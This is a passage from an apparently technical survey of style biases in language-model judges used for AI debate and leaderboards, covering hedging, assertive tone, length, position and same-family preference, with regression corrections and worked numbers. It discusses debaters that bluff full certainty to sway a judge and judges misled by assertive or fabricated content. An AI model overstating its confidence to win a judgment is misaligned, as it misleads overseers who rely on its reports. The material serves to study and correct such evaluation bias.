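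Belem and colleagues instead had GPT-5.4-mini rate, on a five-point scale, which of two texts sounded more certain, showing it each pair in both orders. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for the average individual. People agreed poorly about certainty, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairwise ratings suit a regression on pairs, but Belem and colleagues validated theirs only for two versions of the same claim, whereas debaters defend opposite claims.

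A designer can also ask each debater to state its confidence as a number. This avoids having to interpret tone but relies on the debater's honesty and self-knowledge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models debated policy and, before seeing any opposing argument, put their chances of winning far above the 50% that a rational debater would expect. Reasoning models' estimates were no better than those of ordinary chat models. However, a debater might be better at judging whether an answer is true than at predicting whether it will win.

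### From markers to a covariate

Suppose debater A writes 400 words with six hedges and one booster, and debater B writes 300 words with no hedges and three boosters. Per 1,000 words, A has 15 hedges and 2.5 boosters, and B has 0 and 10. The covariates for the pair are the differences:

z_hedge = 15 − 0 = 15

z_boost = 2.5 − 10 = −7.5

The analyst divides the hedging and booster measures by their respective standard deviations across debates to get z_hedge and z_boost, then adds γ_hedge·z_hedge + γ_boost·z_boost to the log-odds that A wins. If a second model rates the arguments, the covariate is the difference between their scores.

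Rates work better here than Arena's fraction, which handles small counts badly. But a debater can halve its hedge rate by padding the argument to twice the length, so the regression should include length too. Hedges and boosters need separate coefficients, because some judges penalise both.

Paired answers also differ in hedging less often than in layout. According to model ratings in *Feedback Forensics* (2025), one answer admitted its limits or uncertainty more than the other in about 27% of Arena pairs, while one had more structured formatting in 71%. The same number of votes therefore gives a less precise coefficient for hedging.

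### Arena's sentiment control

In April 2025 LMArena extended style control to emojis and emotional tone. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to assign the chatbot's replies in each conversation one of five tones, and instructed the model to ignore the user's messages. LMArena then fitted the regression with and without the original style features.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, emojis and tone only |
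|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had by far the largest effect, and emojis added almost nothing once the regression included tone. Every answer has exactly one tone, so the five tone differences for a pair always add up to zero and one column is redundant. The votes can only show how tones compare with one another, so the coefficients mean little on their own.

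In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests this may be because some users had asked the chatbot to "roast" them.

In a debate, a tone covariate based on these labels would partly measure how much each side rebutted, because a debater has to say that the opponent is mistaken. LMArena's example of a "very negative" reply is blunt but correct in telling the user that Egypt never crossed the Golden Gate Bridge and that the question is nonsense. Its example of a "negative" reply gets a simple riddle wrong. Sentiment is also a poor stand-in for confidence, since an answer can be cheerful but full of doubt, or neutral in tone but certain.

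### How judges respond to epistemic markers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text, as measured against the researchers' own annotations. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, yet the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Perceived assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. But the instructions changed the content as well as the tone, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong.

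*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added epistemic markers to fixed answers. In one task, model judges chose between a correct and an incorrect response to an instruction. Their accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

| Marker on the correct answer | Marker on the wrong answer | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 77.0 | 93.3 |
| None | Hedge | 94.1 | 96.2 |
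| None | Booster | 84.1 | 95.1 |
| Booster | None | 67.4 | 90.9 |
| Hedge | None | 46.8 | 88.3 |
| Hedge | Booster | 52.2 | 90.3 |

Both judges favored plain statements most and hedged ones least. A hedged correct answer therefore did slightly better against a wrong answer that overclaimed than against one that was stated plainly. A single "confidence" scale running from hedges to boosters would not capture this pattern.

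In a related task, people used a reference answer to mark answers right or wrong. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for hedged ones, which seems to conflict with the findings of Hosking and colleagues. The reference answer, which debate judges don't have, probably explains the difference, because it spared people from having to check the facts. GPT-4o also had the reference answer, but hedges still cut its accuracy on correct answers written by GPT-4 from 92.7% to 73.7%. Some of this penalty may have been fair, since hedges such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer" come close to withdrawing the answer.

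Newer experiments have found the same penalty for hedging. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, gave seven models job-interview answers with equivalent content. Confident answers averaged 3.276 on a five-point rubric and hedged ones 2.610, which is about 20% lower. The paper says 25.6% lower, but that is roughly how much higher the confident scores are. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated without the hedge to the same answer with it.

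In the largest of these experiments, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a tentative version of each of their 504 papers, with instructions to preserve the scientific content. Six models then reviewed every version, and all six favoured the confident ones, by ratios from 1.3:1 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 7:1 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Sonnet would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the tentative one.

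The tentative versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, nine times as many as the originals, while the confident versions increased boosters only from 1.9 to 3.2 per 1,000 words. The experiment is therefore mostly a test of heavy hedging. Follow-up edits support this reading, since adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores given by all three reviewers tested, but removing boosters significantly affected only Sonnet's scores.

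Model judges are harder to sway on questions they can already answer correctly. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions about common misconceptions and made the wrong answers assertive and the right ones hesitant. Three model judges were still correct 92.4% to 99.0% of the time. Warning the judges about assertive phrasing raised the accuracy of the two weaker ones to about 96%. Fabricated citations reduced accuracy far more, to between 51.0% and 78.8%. Yin and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unedited answers, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors tone caused.

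In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), hedges and boosters shifted the models' probabilities but rarely changed their verdicts, because most probabilities were already close to 0 or 1. Subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds lowers a probability of 98% to 97%, but it lowers 55% to 43%, which reverses the verdict. Debate is meant for questions on which the judge is unsure, so a bias of the same size would reverse more verdicts in debate.

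An assertive tone can mislead a model even when it knows the answer. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), one model answered questions with or without a note arguing for a wrong answer. Its error rate was 0.9% without a note, 6.6% with a hedged note from another participant, and 49.9% with an assertive note from the session's organiser. Assertive phrasing alone added 16 points of error when the note gave no reasons and 27 when it did. The effect of tone also depends on how the judge is instructed. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate more assertive moved outcome probabilities by 4 to 11 points under an ordinary prompt and 8 to 14 when the judge reasoned through a rubric, but by no more than 2 under the most resistant method.

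### When confidence is evidence

A debater is calibrated if the claims it calls 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. Such a debater's confidence is useful to a judge who knows less. Suppose two calibrated debaters make arguments that the judge finds equally good, but one reports 95% confidence in its answer and the other only 5%. The judge should side with the first debater. Removing the effect of confidence would return the verdict to 50%.

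The case for adjusting for confidence is that a debater can freely claim certainty about any answer. If it does so for every answer, its confidence doesn't help a judge assess any particular one, and a judge who rewards that confidence gives the other debater a reason to claim certainty too. Confidence then reflects habit or training and, like bold type, is unrelated to the question.

Fein and colleagues propose that a good judge should rank direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. No single coefficient for hedging can produce this ranking, because hedging should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one. An analyst without ground-truth labels can't tell which adjustment applies.

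They also removed the signal for stated confidence from inside the reward models, then measured the correlation between the confidence label each model preferred and whether the model had picked the right answer. Full removal raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the signal had evidently been useful. Removing half of the signal gave 0.33 and 0.35, respectively. Partial removal looks safer when it isn't known how full removal would affect a particular judge.

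### A debater who hedges at 70%

In a hypothetical set of 200 debates, an honest debater faces a bluffer. The honest debater reports 70% confidence in each of the first 100 debates and 95% in each of the last 100, and is right at exactly those rates. The bluffer always reports 100% and is right only when the honest debater is wrong.

On content alone, the honest debater has a 70% chance of winning each debate (log-odds of 0.847), because the judge can't follow the extra evidence behind the 95% claims. The judge also favors confidence, by 4 units of log-odds per unit of difference in stated probability. This lowers the honest debater's log-odds by 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 in the first hundred debates and by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 in the second hundred.

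| Method | Honest debater's chance when it states 70% | Chance when it states 95% | Correct verdicts out of 200 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 41% | 66% | 125 | 0.213 |
| Adjustment for confidence | 70% | 70% | 165 | 0.160 |
| Honest debater's stated probability | 70% | 95% | 165 | 0.129 |

Without adjustment, the judge picks the bluffer in each of the first hundred debates and is wrong in 70. The adjustment corrects those 70 verdicts, but it gives the honest debater a 70% chance of being right whether that debater was fairly sure or almost certain. Using the debater's stated probability preserves that difference.

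The last method requires knowing which debater to believe. One way to find out is to score stated probabilities on questions with known answers. The Brier score charges a debater the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Over the first hundred debates the honest debater's average penalty is 0.21 and the bluffer's is 0.70. If the honest debater claimed certainty, its penalty would rise to 0.30. If the bluffer admitted to 30%, its penalty would fall to 0.21. In general, a debater that states q and is right with probability p expects a penalty of

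p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. Honest reporting is therefore the best policy, and a judge can discount the bluffer's certainty according to its record.

The adjustment also assumed that the analyst knew the true coefficient, 4. Suppose the judge can follow some of the extra evidence in the second hundred debates, so content there is worth 2.0 in log-odds. The judge's log-odds for the honest debater are then −0.353 in the first hundred and 1.8 in the second. A regression that gives each debater a constant strength attributes the whole change, 2.153, to a change of 0.25 in the confidence gap, and estimates the coefficient as 8.6. The adjusted verdict becomes 90% in every debate, although the honest debater is right only 70% of the time in the first hundred. This error is hard to avoid because a calibrated debater's confidence has to rise with its chance of being right,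 whereas length may or may not rise with quality.

Paired rendering avoids this problem only if the rewriting changes nothing but the confidence. When Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings, between 37.5% and 64% of the outputs changed how certain the finding sounded. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Even a rewrite meant only to shorten an argument may drop its hedges, in which case the estimated effect of length includes some of the effect of confidence.

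Scoring stated confidence against outcomes needs no style coefficient, but it requires debaters that have learned to report their confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) places rewarding correctness alone at the overconfident end of the reward schemes it covers, and a debater rewarded only for winning has just as little reason to state low confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models to state calibrated confidence and to use each other's stated confidence. That training depends on knowing which answers are correct, so on the questions debate is meant for, a judge would have to trust that the calibration still holds.

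## Bias that remains after adjustment and bias it adds

An analyst who chooses sensible covariates can still subtract the wrong amount of bias, because the regression relies on crude counts to measure style and on an assumption about how the effect of style grows with those counts. Some bias then remains in the adjusted verdict, and the adjustment can add errors that the raw verdict did not have.

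### Omitted features

When a regression leaves out a feature that influences the judge, the features it does include absorb part of the effect. Let the judge add γ_L to the log-odds per unit of length and γ_C per unit of confident tone, and let confidence rise by b units on average for each extra unit of length. A regression on length alone then estimates

γ̂_L = γ_L + b·γ_C

With γ_L = 0.3, γ_C = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5. Correcting by that amount works tolerably for typical arguments, since long ones are usually confident too, but it goes wrong when an argument is longer without being more confident, or more confident without being longer. A debater who writes one unit more than an equally confident opponent gains 0.3 from the judge and loses 0.5 to the correction, ending up 0.2 behind. A debater who sounds one unit more confident at equal length gains 0.4 from the judge and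 loses nothing to the correction.

This is why the formatting coefficients rose when LMSYS dropped length from its regression. Dropping the Markdown features hardly changed the length coefficient, so formatting explains little of the apparent effect of length. However, that check covers only the features LMSYS counted.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that flattery, which a length correction does not adjust for, is associated with shorter responses. Eight models responded to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Across 14,375 responses, those that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. On such data, a correction that raises the scores of short answers also raises the scores of flattering ones.

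### Word count as a proxy

Word count is a poor measure of what judges reward, because extra words can move a verdict in either direction. The judge that Xu and colleagues probed rewarded empty elaboration but penalised obvious filler. If elaboration and filler vary independently, the coefficient for total words is an average of their two effects, weighted by how much each varies:

γ̂ = (γ_E·V_E + γ_F·V_F) / (V_E + V_F)

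Suppose that 100 words of elaboration add 0.5 to the log-odds that the judge picks a debater, and 100 words of filler subtract 0.3. If the two vary equally across debates, the length coefficient is 0.1 per 100 words, so the adjustment subtracts 0.1 for every 100 extra words. A debater with 100 extra words of empty elaboration then keeps 0.4 of an undeserved 0.5, and one with 100 extra words of filler loses 0.1 on top of the judge's own penalty. If the variance of filler is five-thirds that of elaboration, the coefficient is zero, and the judge appears to have no length bias even though elaboration sways it strongly.

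Soumik separated empty length from useful length with two sets of pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no new facts. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was the same text cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Claude's length coefficient could therefore be positive or negative, depending on which kind of pair is more common in the data. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also tested filler, using a fixed string of innocuous padding, and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 in a small Qwen3 model, compared with roughly 0.13 in stronger MiniMax models.

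A covariate that measures the right feature with error corrects too little. Its reliability, r, is the share of its variation that reflects the real feature. If the judge rewards each unit of the feature by γ, the regression estimates only rγ. For example, if the feature is elaboration, γ = 1 and r = 0.6, the adjusted verdict still contains an average bias of 0.4 per unit of real elaboration.

The bias that remains after adjustment can look like good judgement. Suppose a judge responds only to elaboration, and the true side elaborates more by 0.3 units on average. If an analyst with ground-truth labels controls for elaboration using a noisy measure that leaves 40% of its effect in place, the true side will still have an advantage of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the analyst may conclude that the judge can recognise the truth. Adding more debates makes this false finding look more certain, because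 the margin of error shrinks around 0.12 rather than zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed in simulations that the rate of such false positives can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate. Calling length a mediator instead of a confounder doesn't help, because the statistical test is the same for both, as *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* points out.

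### Curves of the wrong shape

Regression adjustment also depends on an assumption about how the reward for length grows with the length gap. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of the longer argument whether it is 100 or 300 words longer than its rival. If half the debates have each gap, the best-fitting straight line through zero rises by 0.16 per 100 words. Adjusting with that line subtracts 0.16 at a gap of 100 words, which leaves more than half of the bonus in place, and 0.48 at a gap of 300 words, which is 0.08 more than the judge added.

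*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) does not assume in advance what shape the relation between length and reward takes. It trains a small second model to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone, alternating between training the two models, and uses the fitted relation to remove the length bias. The fitted curve can capture a reward that levels off or reverses as length increases, but it can also capture real differences in quality that vary with length, so a better fit does not guarantee a fairer correction.

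A flexible curve can also reduce length bias across a whole dataset without removing it among answers to the same question. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward-model scores. On AlpacaEval's prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the correlation turned negative for all four of the state-of-the-art reward models tested, and for three of them it was further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction left the same four models with larger positive correlations than before.

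Differences between prompts can produce this result. Suppose scores rise by 0.1 per unit of length among answers to the same prompt, but by 0.5 per unit from one prompt to another, because some prompts need longer answers and also get better ones. If length varies as much within prompts as between them, the overall slope is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 per unit of length from each score brings the overall slope to zero but leaves a slope of −0.2 within each prompt. Opposing debaters answer the same question, so this correction would penalise whoever wrote more. A regression on the difference between two arguments avoids the error because the question's effect on both scores cancels.

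### Predicting equal length from unequal arguments

If the true side wrote between 80 and 120 words more than its opponent in every debate, the data contain no verdicts at equal length, so a length-controlled score depends on the assumed curve. For example, the true side's log-odds of winning might be 0.76 when it writes 80 words more and 0.84 when it writes 120 more. A straight line through those points gives log-odds of 0.60 at equal length, or a 65% chance of winning. A curve that rises with the square root of the difference in length gives 0.40, or 60%. At a difference of 100 words, the two predictions are only 0.002 apart, so no realistic number of debates would be enough to determine which curve is right.

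Even if the straight line is right, its prediction is imprecise. When the length gap has mean m and standard deviation s, the standard error at zero exceeds the standard error at the mean by a factor of

√(1 + m²/s²)

For gaps spread evenly from 80 to 120 words, the factor is almost nine. An analyst can spot the problem by plotting the gaps before fitting a model. The truncated answers that scored well in the test by Dubois and colleagues benefited from the same weakness, since few of them were close to the baseline's length.

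### Swapping the order and regressing out length

Removing one bias usually leaves the others in place. Xu and colleagues compared several corrections on pools of 30 answers, exactly five of which contained no false statements. They measured recall, the share of those five answers that a ranking placed in its top five. The averages below are for five judges that favoured elaboration.

| Method | Recall |
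|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking | 0.61 |
| Majority vote over both orders | 0.61 |
| Ordinary ranking with length regressed out afterwards | 0.85 |
| Joint regression on quality, elaboration and position | 0.85 |

The vote corrects only for position, and the data already included both orders of every pair, which probably explains why it added nothing.

The third method, residualisation, fits a line to the ordinary scores against length and scores each answer by its distance from the line. It did as well as the joint model because both treat the trend between score and style as the judge's taste. Xu and colleagues claim only practical advantages for the joint model, such as handling position in the same fit. Both methods also benefited from a design in which elaboration was unrelated to quality. The gain was statistically significant for only two of the five judges, those with ten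 pools each. The others had three to five pools, too few for the test to reach significance.

Swapping the order of the answers can also discard correct verdicts. One of Soumik's methods counted a pair as a tie if the judge changed its choice after the swap. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better, this reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%. Accuracy and style bias can also rise together. On another benchmark, a prompt that combined order-swapping, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its bias toward Markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73.

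### Measuring preference for the same model family

Answer quality can confound measures of bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from all four families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers.

Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge family j gives candidate family c, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. It has three parts:

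P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

Here b_c is candidate c's general strength and g_jc is judge j's particular preference for that candidate. The strengths sum to zero, as do each judge's preferences and the preferences for each candidate.

The obvious measure takes the support a judge gives its own family, f, and subtracts the average it gives the other three. Since the other strengths add up to −b_f, their average is −b_f/3, and the measure equals

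(4/3)(b_f + g_ff)

A strong family therefore makes its judge look biased. In the data, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the candidates' Bradley–Terry strengths.

Awuni and colleagues' corrected measure compares judges on the same candidate. It subtracts the average support that family f gets from the other three judges, so b_f cancels and only (4/3)g_ff remains.

| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average for other families | Average from other judges | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
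|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Yi's judge looked unbiased only because Yi's answers were weak. On the corrected measure, every model family gains 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points from its own judge, 6.7 on average. The underlying preference may be stronger, because 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order of the answers changed, and each of those pairs counted as a tie.

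Controlling for length does not remove judges' preference for text from their own model family. In a separate regression, the same-family coefficient was 0.270 without controls and 0.301 with controls for strength, length and other features. Adding a measure of how predictable each text was to the judge reduced a similar estimate from 0.299 to 0.116, although predictable text may also be better.

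The corrected measure would not work for length bias that all the judges share. It compares judges with one another, so a shared preference for long answers cancels out along with answer quality. Family preference matters in debates between different models, but it favours neither side when copies of one model argue both.

### Real merit that the correction removes

Length and merit mix in a similar way when the true side tends to write more. Let τ be the lead the true side earns on merit and z its length advantage, with mean μ and standard deviation s. As in debates between copies of one model, a regression without labels overestimates the judge's length coefficient, γ, by τμ / (μ² + s²). Subtracting the estimated effect of length therefore removes the judge's reward, γz, but also part of τ. What remains is

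τ − τμz / (μ² + s²)

Since z averages μ, the average merit removed is

τ · μ² / (μ² + s²)

The share lost depends only on μ/s, which measures how consistently the true side writes more. The formula is exact when the regression predicts the judge's log-odds and approximate when it predicts yes-or-no verdicts.

The table assumes that length differences are normally distributed and that merit has the same effect in every debate. For the raw verdicts, it also assumes that one standard deviation of length affects the judge's verdict as much as the true side's merit does (γs = τ).

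| μ/s | True side writes more | Merit removed | Wrong verdicts, raw | Wrong verdicts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 6% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 50% | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 98% | 80% | 0.1% | 31% |

Adjustment helps in the first two rows and hurts in the last two. The wrong adjusted verdicts all come from debates in which the true side wrote much more than its opponent, perhaps because it had more to prove. Adjustment removes the same share of merit if the true side usually writes less. The estimated coefficient is then too low, so the correction doesn't fully offset the judge's bias against shorter arguments.

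Real data show similar losses. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, Xu and colleagues' correction for length lowered recall of the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, which ranks seven answers to each prompt, recall fell from 0.58 to 0.52. Recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79 even in a simulation where the judge had no bias and answer length was unrelated to quality, because the correction estimated a coefficient that should have been zero and subtracted the resulting noise.

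*Play Favorites* (2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to longer texts, but the association effectively disappeared once the regression included human scores for the same texts. Correcting for length without the human scores would have removed differences in quality that people also recognised, unless the human raters were also rewarding length. Training a judge to ignore length carries the same risk. Fein and colleagues detected over-correction in reward models trained to have no length bias, and their own further adjustment reduced the over-correction only slightly.

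## Differences between judges, questions and topics

A style correction usually applies one coefficient to every verdict. This works only if all judges respond to style in the same way on every question. An analyst can let the coefficient vary by judge or question, but estimating each additional coefficient requires more debates.

### Separate and partially pooled coefficients

An interaction term lets the effect of one variable depend on another. Suppose judges A and B both read debates, and z is the difference in length between the two arguments. A column b equals 1 when judge B gave the verdict and 0 when judge A did. The length part of the log-odds is then

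γz + δbz

so the length coefficient is γ for judge A and γ + δ for judge B. The same device can separate legal questions from scientific ones. Arena already uses it for screen position, which has its own coefficient in the battles that grow out of ordinary chats.

When debates are close and z has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a style coefficient is roughly 2/√n for n yes-or-no verdicts. With 1,600 verdicts it is 0.05. If the verdicts are split evenly among four judges and four question types, and the analyst fits each combination separately, each coefficient is estimated from 100 verdicts and has a standard error of 0.20. A coefficient as large as the 0.249 that LMSYS found for length would then be hard to distinguish from zero. If two judges each gave half of the verdicts, the difference between their coefficients has twice the standard error of a single shared coefficient,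 so estimating it equally well takes four times as many verdicts.

Partial pooling is a compromise. It assumes that the judges' coefficients follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it moves each judge's own estimate toward the mean:

partially pooled estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the judge's own estimate. Suppose μ and σ are both 0.6 and one judge's verdicts give a coefficient of −0.5. With a standard error of 1.2, the partially pooled estimate is 0.38. With four times as many verdicts, the standard error falls to 0.6 and the estimate to 0.05. With sixteen times as many as in the first case, the estimate is −0.28.

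*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression of this kind, with a term for each pair of competing models, a term for each judge's tendency to choose the first-listed model, and a partially pooled length coefficient for each judge. In its example, a fictional researcher and a model judge compare answers from three language models, and the regression shows a preference for longer answers, particularly in the model judge. The data are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method and is not evidence about real judges. Two judges provide very little information about the spread σ, so the prior largely determines how far pooling moves the estimates. The paper recommends the simpler of two models when they predict the data about equally well, unless theory favours the more complex one.

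### Fifteen judges on the same kind of answers

Xu and colleagues gave fifteen judges the task described earlier, which measures recall of the five fully correct answers in a pool of 30. The elaboration coefficient estimates the reward for empty, authoritative-sounding clauses, and the position coefficient estimates the reward for coming first.

| Judge | Pools | Elaboration | Position | Recall, ordinary | Recall, corrected |
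|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | +1.78 | +0.35 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 10 | +1.45 | +1.08 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | −1.30 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | −2.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | −0.84 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3 | +0.63 | −0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | +1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
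| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | +0.44 | +0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | +1.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | +0.32 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | −0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | +0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | +1.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | +0.05 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | +1.74 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

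Correction raised recall by 0.20 to 0.32 for the five cheaper judges at the top of the table and changed nothing for most of the stronger ones. It slightly lowered recall for Claude Haiku 4.5, which preferred terse answers. DeepSeek Coder is too weak to be useful, since picking five answers at random would give an average recall of 0.17.

The size of the elaboration coefficients depends on the prior, because verdicts on fixed texts cannot separate elaboration from quality. Xu and colleagues compare the coefficients across judges because the covariate, prior and pool design were the same throughout. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 come from a single pool each.

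Among the fourteen usable judges, those with lower recall before correction tended to gain more from it (rank correlation −0.84). Part of this is a ceiling effect, because a judge that already finds all five answers cannot improve. A gain of zero therefore does not mean a judge is unbiased. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a larger elaboration coefficient than Phi-4, yet only Phi-4 gained from the correction.

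Several of the strong judges also had large position coefficients, which the data do identify. With a coefficient of +1.36, Claude Opus 4.8 would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. This bias did not harm its ranking because the model saw every pair in both orders, but the bias could decide a debate that the model reads only once.

Strong judges in this set cost 10 to 100 times as much per comparison as weak ones. People who need many verdicts, for example for debate training, therefore have a reason to choose the cheaper judges, which had the largest elaboration coefficients.

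### The error from sharing one coefficient

Taken at face value, the coefficients are 1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Their average is 0.64, which is 1.14 too low for Llama and 1.14 too high for Haiku.

| Judge | Chance for the elaborate argument | After subtracting 0.64 | After subtracting the judge's own coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 76% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 24% | 50% |

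The shared correction removes about a third of Llama's bias and more than doubles Haiku's. The two errors cancel if both judges read every debate and the analyst averages their log-odds, but not if each debate goes to only one judge or a training run replaces one judge with the other. Xu and colleagues warn that mixing two judges in a model with a single bias coefficient backfires.

### Comparing judges on identical texts

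The difference between two judges' style coefficients is easier to identify than either coefficient alone. If both judges read the same texts and respond equally to quality, subtracting one judge's log-odds from the other's cancels the quality terms. Suppose judge A prefers an elaborate argument to a terse one with log-odds of 1.0, and judge B does so with log-odds of 0.2. A's style coefficient is then 0.8 higher than B's. The two coefficients might be 1.0 and 0.2 if the arguments are equally good, or 0.5 and −0.3 if the elaborate argument's higher quality adds 0.5 to each judge's log-odds.

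Partial pooling has the same limitation. Verdicts on shared texts can show how far each judge is from the average, but the average still depends on an assumption about how quality relates to style.

Judges seldom respond equally to quality, however. Another group, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, gives each judge k a sensitivity aₖ that multiplies the difference in strength:

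log-odds that i beats j = aₖ(θᵢ − θⱼ)

In one pool of eight judges, the estimates ranged from 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.511 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo. If two competitors differ in strength by 0.5, the DeepSeek judge picks the stronger one 50.6% of the time and the Kimi judge 85%.

Ignoring these differences can bias a ranking, and more data can then make the wrong result look more certain. In simulations, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true strengths less often as the number of comparisons grew, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates. On Chatbot Arena conversations judged by ten models, allowing for sensitivity raised the rank correlation with the human ranking from 0.970 to 0.996, although the human voters may reward style too.

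A judge's sensitivity affects how much harm its style coefficient does. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a style coefficient of 0.5 will prefer an elaborate argument to a terse one that is up to 1 unit better. With a sensitivity of 4 and a style coefficient of 1, a judge will do this only when the terse argument is up to 0.25 units better, so it makes fewer mistakes because of style despite its larger style coefficient.

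The model has no known answers to use, so it estimates each judge's sensitivity from agreement with a ranking that the judges jointly produce. If most of the judges reward length, the joint ranking will too, and a judge that ignores length may receive less weight. Xu, Tan and colleagues leave shared biases to future work. Their main model also gives each judge the same sensitivity for all questions, although a preliminary illustration lets sensitivity vary with question length. Question length is the same for both sides, so it favours neither by itself. But if a judge follows the content less well on long questions, style will have more influence on its decisions about them.

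### Individual Arena users

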